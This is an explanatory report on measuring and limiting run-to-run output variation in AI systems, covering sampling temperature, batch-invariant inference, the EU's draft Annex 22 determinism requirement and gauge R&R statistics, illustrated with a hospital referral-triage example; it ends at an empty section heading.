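# Limits on run-to-run variation in AI systems: what regulators can specify

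## Run-to-run variability and what a limit on it must state

Run-to-run variability is the difference among the outputs that one unchanged AI system gives when it receives the same input repeatedly. Most systems that generate text or images vary in this way because the software picks part of the output at random. Regulators routinely set numerical limits on variation in other products. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the intergovernmental body for measuring instruments, gives the example of a grocery scale that must show between 999.5 and 1,000.5 grams when a one-kilogram weight sits on it. A similar number for an AI system has no meaning until the regulator specifies what it limits, for which inputs, and how to check it.

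Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read referral letters from family doctors. For each letter, the system returns an urgency score from 0 to 100 and a written summary, and staff book patients with high scores first. If a letter scores 72 on Monday and 55 when a clerk resubmits it on Tuesday, the patient moves down the queue by chance.

Researchers have tested language models on a very similar task. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage* used real referral texts and found a mean accuracy of 68.7% in one condition and 73.4% in another. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* compared 23 models and found that the best ones fell within the range reported for human triage, which is only moderately reproducible.

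### How a model samples its output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a number $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text as input. A different draw near the beginning of a summary can therefore change the rest of it.

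The $T$ in the formula is the temperature. Suppose the model is about to write "urgent", "soon" or "routine", with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces variation in the output but also changes the average answer, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

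A random seed, by contrast, makes the draws repeatable without changing the probabilities. Computers make "random" draws with a procedure that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value, called the seed, so the same seed gives the same draws. Cohere, a model developer, tells its customers that repeating a seed will reproduce the same tokens, but warns that updates to the model may invalidate the seed. When OpenAI introduced seeds in 2023, it promised only that outputs would "mostly" match.

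Requiring temperature 0 and a fixed seed may not eliminate run-to-run variation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0 because of the computing set-up. Such controls are also being withdrawn. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit temperature and two related sampling settings, and some values of these settings return an error. A limit should therefore generally apply to the probability distribution over outputs. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) defines that distribution as conditional on the model snapshot, the settings, the user's prompt and any hidden system prompt.

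### Error, rewording and updates

Someone who calls the referral system inconsistent might mean any of several faults, and a limit on run-to-run variability addresses only one of them. An example of run-to-run variability is a letter about a swollen joint that scores 27, 31 and 30 on three runs.

If the letter scores 30 every time but the hospital's rheumatologists agree that it deserves 80, the score has error but no variability. In real systems, too, repeatable answers can be wrong. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, ran 608 medical cases 100 times each under five prompts on three models, producing 912,000 outputs. For the one model whose answers physicians had graded, four of the five prompts showed no significant difference in repeatability between right and wrong diagnoses. The models are old by now, but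 a newer model could also repeat the same wrong answer. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) also warns that consistency does not imply correctness when presenting its own results, in which accuracy over five runs had a standard deviation of at most 0.58 percentage points.

Sensitivity to rewording is a third fault. The family doctor writes "cannot grip a cup" instead of "reduced grip strength", and the score goes from 30 to 45. Whether rewording or plain repetition has more effect seems to depend on the system and the task. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), a small OpenAI model at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats and 57% of runs with altered inputs. In an earlier study, *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, repetition accounted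 for 14% of the total variation and the wording of the prompt for only 4.2%. A test has to repeat the exact input to separate the two effects. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran each reworded item only once, so it treats its figure for rewording as an upper bound that includes some run-to-run variability.

The last fault is change over time. The supplier installs a new model version in March, and the unchanged swollen-joint letter now averages 38, though each version may be steady on its own. Updates are the obvious cause, but *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* cautions that the output distribution might shift even when the model snapshot does not change. If so, a hundred runs on one afternoon would describe only that afternoon's outputs.

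### Variance, quantiles and confidence intervals

Suppose letter A scores 27, 29, 30, 31 and 33 on five runs. The mean is 30. The distances from the mean are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3, their squares are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, and the average of the squares is 4. That average is the variance. Its square root, 2, is the standard deviation, which is easier to read because it is in the same units as the score. (When a tester uses a sample to estimate the variance of all possible runs, the usual formula divides by one less than the number of runs.)

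A quantile marks a position in the ordered results, so roughly 5% of runs fall at or below the 5% quantile. Quantiles are useful because a standard deviation is a poor measure of rare, extreme results. Suppose two systems score the same urgent letter repeatedly. The first gives it 64 half the time and 76 the other half, a standard deviation of 6. The second gives it 70 on 99 runs out of 100 and 10 on the remaining one, a standard deviation of 5.97. Both meet a limit of 6, although the second sends one urgent patient in a hundred to the bottom of the queue. The 5% quantile is 64 for the first system and 70 for the second, which makes the dangerous system look safer. Only a quantile below 1%, or a direct limit on how often an urgent letter scores under, say, 40, would reveal the problem.

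All these figures come from a finite number of runs, so they are uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If 20 runs of letter A give a standard deviation of 2, the interval for the true standard deviation is about 1.5 to 2.9, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. With 200 runs, it narrows to about 1.8 to 2.2.

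### Separating the runs from the letters

A hospital's log of scores mixes two sources of spread: letters differ from each other, and runs of one letter differ too. The law of total variance separates them. With $Y$ for the score and $x$ for the letter,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)]+\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[Y\mid x])$$

The first term on the right is the variance among runs of the same letter, averaged over letters. The second is the variance among the letters' average scores.

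Suppose letters A and B arrive equally often. Letter A averages 30 with a run-to-run standard deviation of 2, and letter B averages 70 with a run-to-run standard deviation of 6. The run-to-run variances are 4 and 36, so the first term is their average, 20. The averages 30 and 70 are each 20 from their midpoint of 50, so the second term is 20 squared, or 400. The total is 420.

Nearly all of that 420 comes from the system distinguishing urgent letters from routine ones, which is its job. A regulator who capped the total would mostly be limiting this useful variation. A system that returned 50 for every letter would have a total variance of zero and be worthless. Another system might average 40 on letter A and 60 on letter B, with a run-to-run standard deviation of about 18 on both. Its total variance would also be 420, but 320 of that would come from the runs and only 100 from the letters,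 so the hospital would be unwise to use it.

Wang applies the same split to tests of language models and insists that anyone who reports "noise" must specify which part. The parts can differ between tasks with similar average scores. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, describes two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables and one about formal logic, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent from run to run on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next.

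### The six parts of a limit

A usable limit for the referral system might read: "For version 3.1 with its filed prompt and settings, the run-to-run variance of the urgency score, averaged over letters drawn at random from last year's referrals, must not exceed 25. The supplier must show this with 95% confidence." Leaving out any part of this wording would make the limit ambiguous.

1. The configuration: model version, prompts, tools, settings and computing set-up. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the model and its temperature as fixed choices, and the test item, the wording and the repeat as random. More runs average out the random parts, but no number of runs at one setting reveals what happens at another. Defaults count as settings. Anthropic notes that a request with no stated effort level runs at "medium" on Claude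 Opus 5.5 and at "high" on Claude Fable 5.2, so a customer who changes only the model's name has changed two things.

2. The quantity measured. The urgency score is already a number. The summary is not, and it needs a scoring function, a rule that turns an output into a number or a pass or fail, before anyone can ask whether its variance means much. The choice of quantity moves the answer a good deal. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), variation within a single model made up about 11% of the total variance when the researchers scored the quality of the output, and about 34% when they scored its quantity.

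3. The input mix, meaning the kinds of letter and how often each arrives. With letters A and B equally common, the run-to-run variance is 20 and the system passes. At a clinic where four letters in five resemble B, it is 29.6 and the same system fails. A fixed set of test letters also supports a narrower claim than a random sample does. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the confidence intervals for the wider claim are larger.

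4. The statistic limited: a variance, a quantile, the share of runs that fail, or something else. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) ran a suite of physics software tasks five times on each of ten model deployments. The average scores barely moved, with a typical standard deviation of 0.0126 on a scale where the deployments scored between 0.6 and 0.81. Yet 49 of the 280 pairings of deployment and task changed between pass and fail at least once. A limit on the average would have found almost nothing to object to. Averaging over letters has the same weakness: letter B has a variance of 36, well over 25, and passes in the company of letter A.

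5. The threshold, here 25. Nothing in the mathematics supplies it. OIML calls the choice of such limits a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of a deviation. For the hospital, that means asking how many points on the score it takes to delay someone's appointment.

6. The confidence with which the supplier must show compliance. The true variance is never visible, only an estimate from a sample. A regulator can ask for an upper confidence bound, a value computed from the sample so that the true variance exceeds it only 5% of the time, and require that bound to be no more than 25.

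### False acceptance and false rejection

Even a fully specified limit leads to some wrong verdicts. A test can pass a system that breaches the limit (false acceptance) or fail one that meets it (false rejection). OIML calls the probabilities of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, after the party each error usually harms, and the consumer here is a patient.

Suppose the limit applies to a single letter and allows a standard deviation of at most 5. One supplier's system has a true standard deviation of 6 and should fail, while another's has one of 4 and should pass. The tester can accept any system whose sample standard deviation is 5 or less, or demand 95% confidence that the true value is within the limit, which requires a lower sample value. If the scores follow a bell curve and the runs are independent, the chances of a wrong verdict are as follows.

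| Runs | Highest sample value accepted | Chance of passing the bad system | Chance of failing the good system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 29% | 12% |
| 10 | 3.0 (95% confidence) | 1% | 82% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 4.4 (95% confidence) | under 0.01% | 7% |

With ten runs, the stricter rule protects patients but also fails most of the good systems. According to OIML, with a given measuring procedure, moving the acceptance limit to reduce the risk of false acceptance raises the risk of false rejection, and vice versa. Better measurement reduces both risks, and for an AI system that mostly means more runs. A regulator can therefore hold the risk of false acceptance at 5% or below and let the supplier decide how many runs to pay for to avoid a false rejection.

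The number of runs needed to show compliance rises steeply as a system's true standard deviation approaches the limit. A supplier whose system has a true standard deviation of 4.8 would need about 2,600 runs of that one letter for a 90% chance of passing at 95% confidence, and might find it cheaper to build a system that varies less.

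## Requiring the same output every time

The strictest limit on run-to-run variability requires that the same input always give the same output. In July 2025, European medicines inspectors proposed such a rule for AI in drug factories. It appeared in a draft addition to the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which set out how companies must make medicines. The draft would keep language models out of the most consequential factory decisions. The inspectors have since begun to reconsider it.

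### Draft Annex 22

A working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the text with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. The European Commission opened a public consultation on 7 July 2025, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*.

PIC/S's *Annex 22* concerns AI models in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models with deterministic output, which it defines as identical outputs for identical inputs. Models that might give different outputs for the same input "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The annex also excludes generative AI, large language models and models that keep learning during use from these applications. In non-critical work, a factory may use a language model if qualified staff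 take responsibility for checking that its outputs are suitable.

Under these rules, a factory could use a model that sorts photographs of vials into "accept" and "reject", provided the same image file always gets the same result. It could not use a language model to decide which reported production faults are serious. The annex does not cover the hospital's referral system, but that system does much the same job as the language model, and a health regulator could copy the rule.

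Besides determinism, the draft requires a manufacturer to set performance criteria before testing begins, at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. The manufacturer must test on enough representative data for adequate statistical confidence, and must consider retesting after any change to the model or the system around it.

### The reconsideration

The drug industry objected to the restriction. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked the regulators to stop limiting the annex to deterministic models and to explain what they would expect of non-deterministic ones. EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 public comments on the draft. At a meeting that February, industry associations asked the agency to consider language models even for critical applications, within a "robust risk-based framework".

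Brendan Cuddy chairs the EMA inspectors' working group. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, an interview with O'Connell (2026), he said the drafters must decide whether the text can move away from distinguishing deterministic from probabilistic models and towards a model's impact on product quality and patient safety.

EMA held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first question for experts in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* is "How could we accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models in Annex 22?" EMA also asked how reliably guardrails (protective controls around a model) can catch fabricated data, and whether any critical decisions are beyond what guardrails and human oversight, in any combination, can make safe enough. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists only speakers from industry or professional associations for all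 six topics, so the presentations probably leaned towards relaxing the rule. The drafting group was to review the contributions in a closed session on the second day.

EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting on data and AI, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. The agency expected the workshop to produce a report, and in mid-August Drapeau's *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026) still described the report as forthcoming. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reported that the annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November. The exclusion therefore remains the published proposal, though that may soon change.

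### Why a language model varies at temperature 0

The draft sets no procedure for checking that a model is deterministic, and repeated runs cannot prove that it is. If 1,000 independent runs of one letter all match, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of runs would differ. To guarantee that the output never varies, a supplier has to show that the software cannot produce different results, which requires knowing what causes the variation.

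At temperature 0 there is no random draw, but the numbers $z_v$ that determine which token is most probable can still differ from run to run.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1230 and 4 first, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model adds very long lists of numbers, and each small discrepancy feeds into later calculations.

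The order changes because a server usually handles several customers' requests together, in a batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies this as the main cause. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up one request's whole sum by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals. This groups the same numbers differently, which changes the rounding.

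The discrepancy is usually too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. The same referral letter could score 72 on Monday and 55 on Tuesday because other hospitals sent more letters on Tuesday.

Thinking Machines found that the unpredictable order in which cores finish, which engineers have often blamed for varying outputs, plays no part when a typical language model produces text. If the server receives the same set of requests again, it returns the same outputs. A supplier could therefore truthfully call its server deterministic while every customer sees answers vary, because no customer controls what the others send. A rule about "identical inputs" must specify that it means one user's input, whatever else the server is doing.

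### Batch-invariant inference

Thinking Machines' remedy is to fix the order of addition for each request, whatever the size of the batch. The company calls this batch invariance. Its engineers had to change three kinds of operation that involve long sums.

For matrix multiplication, one of these operations, the engineers used a single method at every batch size, which reduced performance by about 20% compared with the standard software library. The hardest operation was attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Standard software splits a long sum into more or fewer pieces depending on how busy the processor is, so the size of the pieces varies. The engineers fixed the size instead. They always split a sum over 1,000 elements into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas the usual method might split it into four pieces of 250 one time and a different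 number of pieces the next.

In one test, Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, wrote about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. With standard software, it produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

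That first difference between the outputs was harmless because Queens is in New York City. A rule requiring identical text would still treat it as a breach, just as it would a changed urgency score.

The engineers measured speed separately, on a smaller model. Producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. Improving the attention step cut that to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with the standard software. They had not put much effort into optimisation, so a more mature version might be faster. A hospital that scores a few hundred letters a day would hardly notice the delay, but a supplier with millions of users would have noticeably higher computing bills.

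Batch invariance does not guarantee the same answer on different equipment. Thinking Machines notes that a calculation that repeats exactly on one machine may give a different result on another processor or software version. A hospital that rents a model over the internet also cannot implement batch invariance on its own.

*LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial tasks, found 100% consistency at temperature 0 in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but 12.5% in the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Raising the temperature slightly, to 0.2, affected some tasks far more than others. One of the small models fell to 56.25% on questions it had to answer from retrieved documents, but stayed at 100% on summaries and on writing database queries. Drift on the retrieval tasks also grew when more requests ran at once, which fits the batching explanation.

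The study rates the small models as low risk and suitable for all regulated tasks, which looks too generous. Its percentages are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 runs per condition, and 16 matching runs are compatible with a system that gives a different answer 17% of the time. A bank that chose its model on this basis might also sacrifice accuracy for repeatable answers. The Feynman test suggests that this sacrifice is unnecessary, because a model about twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B became fully repeatable once the engineers changed the software that runs it.

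A language model that runs at temperature 0 on batch-invariant software meets the draft annex's definition of a deterministic model, and so does one that samples at temperature 1 with a fixed seed, but the annex excludes both by name. If the drafters want to keep that exclusion, they need a reason other than variation in output between runs.

### The case for determinism

The draft gives no reason for requiring determinism. An article on validation published by ISPE describes language models as unsuitable for critical GMP decisions, in a discussion of transparency, explainability, traceability and risk management. The practical argument seems to be that inspectors must be able to audit a decision, engineers must be able to reproduce a fault, and test results must predict how the system will behave in use.

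Suppose a patient complains about a long wait, and an inspector auditing the system wants to know what score the letter received and why. A reliable log is enough to show the score. Running the letter again on a deterministic system also helps check that nobody has altered the log, but it does not explain the score, because it only produces the same number. Asking the model for its reasons does not settle the question either. As Drapeau points out, the explanation is more model output and may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

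Determinism helps an inspector who wants to experiment. To find out whether the phrase "reduced grip strength" lowered the score, the inspector can delete it and run the letter again. On a deterministic system, any change in the score must come from the deletion. If the scores instead varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6, the inspector would need about 63 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect. The extra runs would take only a few minutes of computing, so the benefit of determinism here is small.

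**Reproducing faults.** This premise is stronger. The system described earlier gave an urgent letter a score of 70 on 99 runs out of 100 and 10 on the other. An engineer trying to reproduce the low score would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once, whereas one run is enough on a deterministic system. An engineer who did fewer runs on the variable system might wrongly conclude that the complaint was a clerical error.

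The engineer, however, needs only to replay one particular run, which is a weaker requirement than zero variation. The supplier could let the system draw a new seed for every request, record it, and use batch-invariant software. Two submissions of the same letter could then receive different scores, but the engineer could reproduce either score exactly.

**Validation** shows, before use, that a system does its job. If a letter from a deterministic system passes the test once, it will always pass as long as nobody changes the configuration, but with a variable system one pass shows only that the letter can pass. In an interview published by *Bioprocess Online* (2026), the validation specialist Köllisch accepts that this rules out the traditional method of comparing each output with a fixed expected result, but adds that good manufacturing practice (GMP) already has statistical methods for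 processes that vary, such as the visual inspection of drugs.

Determinism also gives testers only a limited advantage, because almost no letter that arrives next year will be identical to a test letter. For example, a deterministic system might always misjudge the same 2% of letters, while a variable one has a 2% chance of misjudging any letter on any run. A tester who runs 1,000 randomly chosen letters through either system once should expect 20 errors, with the same uncertainty. In both cases the tester has to generalise from a sample. The measures in the draft already depend on this, since sensitivity and specificity, for instance, are error rates estimated from a sample.

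### Objections to a determinism rule

A fixed seed makes a draw repeatable but not necessarily correct. If the supplier of the 70-or-10 system fixes the seed, there is a one in a hundred chance that the urgent letter will score 10 every time. The system's measured variance would then be zero, but the outcome for this patient would be worse. A clerk who suspects an error and resubmits the letter will get the same score, which will seem to confirm it. Similar letters might also get the wrong score, because a fixed seed supplies the same random numbers for every letter.

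A zero-variance test also does not detect a system that is always wrong. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance adviser, describes a real case in Pharmaceutical Online. A drug company's AI tool for classifying the seriousness of production faults rated every fault at one site as medium or low. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the tool gave a low rating when it did not find words such as "sterile". Quality staff approved each classification because it looked plausible, and reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared the sites. Running any of those reports again would not have revealed the error, because the tool would have repeated it.

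A deterministic system can also give different outputs when a prompt is reworded or an image changes slightly. In the vial example, two photographs of the same vial are slightly different files, so a deterministic model might accept the vial in one and reject it in the other. The factory would still comply with the rule requiring identical outputs for identical inputs, even though its inspection results varied between photographs.

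Opponents of the rule also point out that people vary. Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice*, argues that regulators should treat a variable AI system somewhat like a human inspector. People who inspect sterile drugs miss some defects, and the same inspector may reach a different verdict on another day. The industry deals with this through Knapp testing, in which inspectors examine a set of containers repeatedly and testers work out how often each container gets rejected. An automated machine is acceptable if it performs at least as well as the inspectors. Drapeau makes a similar point about potency tests that use living cells. These tests naturally vary, and drug companies control them with predefined limits and monitoring.

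The precedent is good because it shows that medicines regulators can accept a measured probability of error in a safety-critical task. But the comparison with people has limits. Klimas concedes that unexpected AI failures can be more abrupt and more systemic than human ones, and would accept continued exclusion for some uses, such as irreversible decisions to release a batch of medicine. If twenty factories use the same model, they may well all make the same mistake, whereas twenty human inspectors would make somewhat different ones.

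### Necessary for investigation, or merely useful

Defenders of determinism can accept most of these objections. They can argue that repeatability is necessary for a proper investigation without claiming that it makes a system safe. The draft annex supports this reading, since it requires evidence of performance as well as determinism. A system that always gave the wrong score would be deterministic but would fail the performance criteria, so such a system is not an argument against the annex as a whole.

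Exact repeatability is not strictly necessary for an investigation. Investigators regularly deal with human errors that nobody can replay, using records, interviews and how often the same error has happened before. An AI system that cannot be replayed exactly can still be tested repeatedly, which is more than an investigator can do with an inspector who made a mistake while tired. Repeatability makes the investigation faster and its conclusions firmer. That seems a good reason to require it where it adds little expense, but a weaker reason to ban every system that lacks it.

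The need to investigate also supports only a replay requirement, which a system with recorded seeds can meet. Justifying zero variation requires an argument about what happens when someone submits the same input twice, and there is a reasonable one. Suppose a model wrongly approves a faulty batch record 10% of the time, with a fresh draw on each attempt. A worker under pressure who submits the record five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval. A deterministic system would give the same answer every time. In the hospital, it would at least give two patients with identical letters the same score.

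The factory could deal with this without a ban on sampling by making the first answer binding and logging every further attempt. Determinism would not fully stop the worker, who could still change a few words and try again. A regulator might reasonably require determinism for the urgency score, where a difference between two runs moves a patient in the queue, and let the wording of the summary vary.

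Even the replay requirement depends on the supplier keeping the whole configuration, including a compatible type of processor. Drapeau regards a vendor's changes to a hosted model as part of a harder problem than random output, because the customer may not be able to see them. If a supplier retires version 3.1 after a year and a patient complains after eighteen months, the recorded seed is useless. A replay rule would therefore have to state how long the supplier must keep each version working.

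## Repeatability and reproducibility in measurement-system analysis

A regulator that lets the urgency score vary must decide how much variation is too much. Manufacturers ask the same question about measuring instruments, and they usually answer it with an experiment called a gauge R&R study. General Motors developed the method in the 1960s, and the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade body, took it over in 1989 (Wheeler, 2011, *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies*). "R&R" stands for repeatability, the agreement among repeated readings under the same conditions, and reproducibility, the agreement when the operator or equipment changes.

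### How a gauge study works

In the usual design, two or more operators each measure the same three to ten parts two or three times. Suppose Ann and Ben each measure three steel pins twice. Their readings, in thousandths of a millimetre above the intended length, are as follows.

| | Pin 1 | Pin 2 | Pin 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9, 11 | 19, 21 | 29, 31 | 20 |
| Ben | 11, 13 | 21, 23 | 34, 36 | 23 |

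The analyst splits the variance of these readings into four components.

The first comes from repeat readings. Whenever Ann or Ben measures a pin twice, each reading differs from the average of the two by 1, so the sample variance is 2.

The second comes from the operators. Ann averages 20 and Ben 23, and the variance of those two averages is 4.5. Chance would produce some gap even between identical operators, so the analyst subtracts an allowance of 0.5, which leaves an operator variance of 4.

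But the gap between Ben's readings and Ann's varies by pin. He reads 2 higher on the first two pins and 5 higher on the third, perhaps because he holds long pins at a slight angle. Statisticians call this an interaction between operator and part, and its variance here is 0.5, again after an allowance for chance. The last component is the real difference between the pins, which average 11, 21 and 32.5. The same procedure gives a part variance of 115.

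The operator and interaction components together make up reproducibility. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) gives the standard formula for the variance that the measuring process itself adds:

$$\sigma_{\text{gauge}}^2=\sigma_{\text{repeat}}^2+\sigma_{\text{repro}}^2=2+4.5=6.5$$

Adding the part variance gives a total variance of 121.5. This applies the law of total variance again, with the variation within a part split further.

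Engineers then calculate two summary figures. The percentage of study variation compares the gauge's standard deviation with the total:

$$\%\,\text{study variation}=100\times\frac{\sigma_{\text{gauge}}}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}=100\times\frac{2.55}{11.02}=23\%$$

The number of distinct categories is roughly the number of groups into which the gauge can reliably sort the parts. The formula, as the statistical software company JMP gives it, is

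$$\text{ndc}=1.41\times\frac{\sigma_{\text{part}}}{\sigma_{\text{gauge}}}=1.41\times\frac{10.72}{2.55}=5.9$$

which the engineer rounds down to 5.

*Measurement Systems Analysis*, the AIAG manual (Down, Czubak and colleagues, 2010), gives the customary thresholds for these figures. A gauge that accounts for less than 10% of the study variation is generally acceptable. Between 10% and 30%, it may be acceptable, depending on the importance of the measurement and the cost of a better device. Above 30%, it is unacceptable. Ann and Ben's gauge falls in the middle band. The number of distinct categories should be at least 5.

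Three pins and two operators are too few to judge a real gauge, but ordinary studies are not much larger. A common design uses ten parts, three operators and two readings, according to *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*. If the parts follow a bell curve, their true standard deviation could be between about 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate from a sample of ten. For three operators, the range is about 0.5 to 6.3 times. A factory has to pay people to take each reading, but an AI system can score hundreds of letters overnight, so a regulator has no reason to copy these sample sizes.

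### Wheeler's criticism of the percentages

If a gauge has a standard deviation of 3 and the parts have a standard deviation of 10, the total standard deviation is the square root of 9 + 100, or 10.44. The gauge's standard deviation is 28.7% of the total and the parts' is 95.8%, which add up to 124.5%. Wheeler objects that figures like these are not proportions of anything. Variances, unlike standard deviations, do add up, and the gauge accounts for 8.3% of the total variance and the parts for 91.7%.

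SPC for Excel's *Three Ways to Analyze a Gage RR* works through the AIAG's own example data and gets 26.68% of the total standard deviation for the gauge and 96.37% for the parts, which add up to more than 100%. The gauge's share of the variance is only 7.1%, so reading the first figure as "a quarter of the variation comes from the gauge" overstates that share by a factor of nearly four. One reader of Wheeler's column wrote that he had never understood how a gauge could be unacceptable when the parts made up over 90% of the variation. This can happen because a gauge with 30% of the standard deviation accounts for only 9% of the variance.

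Wheeler prefers the intraclass correlation, which is the part variance divided by the total variance. It equals the correlation between two measurements of the same item. Minitab's *Is my measurement system acceptable?* gives his classes: a gauge is first class at 0.80 or above and second class from 0.50 to 0.80. The gauge above scores 0.92, so it is first class. Wheeler's scale is far more lenient than the AIAG's, since measurement error in a gauge at 0.80 accounts for 45% of the study variation, which would fail the AIAG's test outright.

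One of Wheeler's critics defended the percentages in the comments, pointing out that engineers adopted standard deviations in 1962, when they did these calculations by hand. Another reader, who shared some of Wheeler's doubts, conceded that a standard deviation at least has the same units as the measurement. Wheeler is right about the arithmetic, but the correction changes only how people interpret the figure. Squaring the percentages keeps gauges in the same order, so a limit of 30% of the standard deviation passes the same gauges as a limit of 9% of the variance.

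The AIAG marks are stricter than Wheeler's classes, and Minitab attributes the difference to their uses. The AIAG marks come from car making, where measurements must be precise enough to check tight tolerances. Wheeler's classes come from process improvement, where the instrument has to detect a shift in a production process's average, which even a noisy instrument can do with enough readings. A hospital that acts on one score for each letter has needs closer to a car maker's, while a health authority that tracks average urgency across thousands of letters could tolerate much noisier scores.

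Down and colleagues themselves say that using the marks as the only test of a gauge is "NOT an acceptable practice." But a commenter from the semiconductor industry reported that auditors often insisted on the AIAG's methods, and that an industry consortium had to write a white paper to help companies respond. A regulator that publishes an illustrative number for AI systems should expect auditors to treat it as a rule.

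### How the choice of letters decides the verdict

In a gauge study of the referral system, the letters are the parts. The operators are the conditions that may change in use but are not meant to change the score, such as the server, the company that hosts the model or the wording of the prompt. The gauge's standard deviation is the spread the system adds to a single letter's score.

Suppose that spread is 3 points, and three testers choose different letters.

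| Letters tested | Standard deviation of the letters' averages | Share of total standard deviation | Share of variance | Distinct categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half average 10, half average 90 | 40 | 7.5% | 0.6% | 18 |
| A moderate mix | 10 | 28.7% | 8.3% | 4 |
| Similar cases of joint pain | 5 | 51.4% | 26.5% | 2 |

The system behaves identically in all three studies. By the AIAG's percentages, it is acceptable in the first, possibly acceptable in the second and unacceptable in the third. In the second, it also falls short of five distinct categories. Wheeler's method corrects the arithmetic but is still sensitive to the choice of parts, with intraclass correlations of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.74 in the three studies.

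Down and colleagues warn that a supplier might lower the percentage by making parts outside the normal range for the study. Testers can do the same in good faith. An engineer commenting on Wheeler's *Gauge R&R Methods Compared* (2013) wrote that he chose parts ranging from too small to too large to test whether the gauge could tell good parts from bad. He noticed that the range he chose greatly affected the result.

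A gauge study can mislead when the items measured vary widely. *Uncertainty-quantified Pulse Signal Recovery from Facial Video using Regularized Stochastic Interpolants* (2026) used one to test an AI system that reads a person's pulse from a video of their face, and concluded that the system was precise enough because most of the variation came from the items measured. That shows only that the items differed more than repeated readings of the same item did. With a varied enough sample, the system could pass this test and still make errors large enough to matter to a patient.

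The same effect complicates comparisons between models. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), each AI agent analysed 40 simulated financial datasets three times and decided each time whether returns were predictable. Two runs on identical data disagreed 12% of the time for the model Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Variation between repeat runs accounted for 26%, 41% and 46% of the variance of a single decision, respectively. Sol looks only slightly worse than Opus on the first measure but much worse on the second. The figures imply that Sol's conclusions differed less between datasets, which makes a similar amount of noise a larger share of the total.

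A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring a random sample of real letters. Even then, a clinic whose patients all have similar complaints would get a worse percentage than a general hospital using the same system. The clinic's patients might not be worse off, because changing the order of two equally urgent patients does little harm.

### Choosing the operators and repeating the readings

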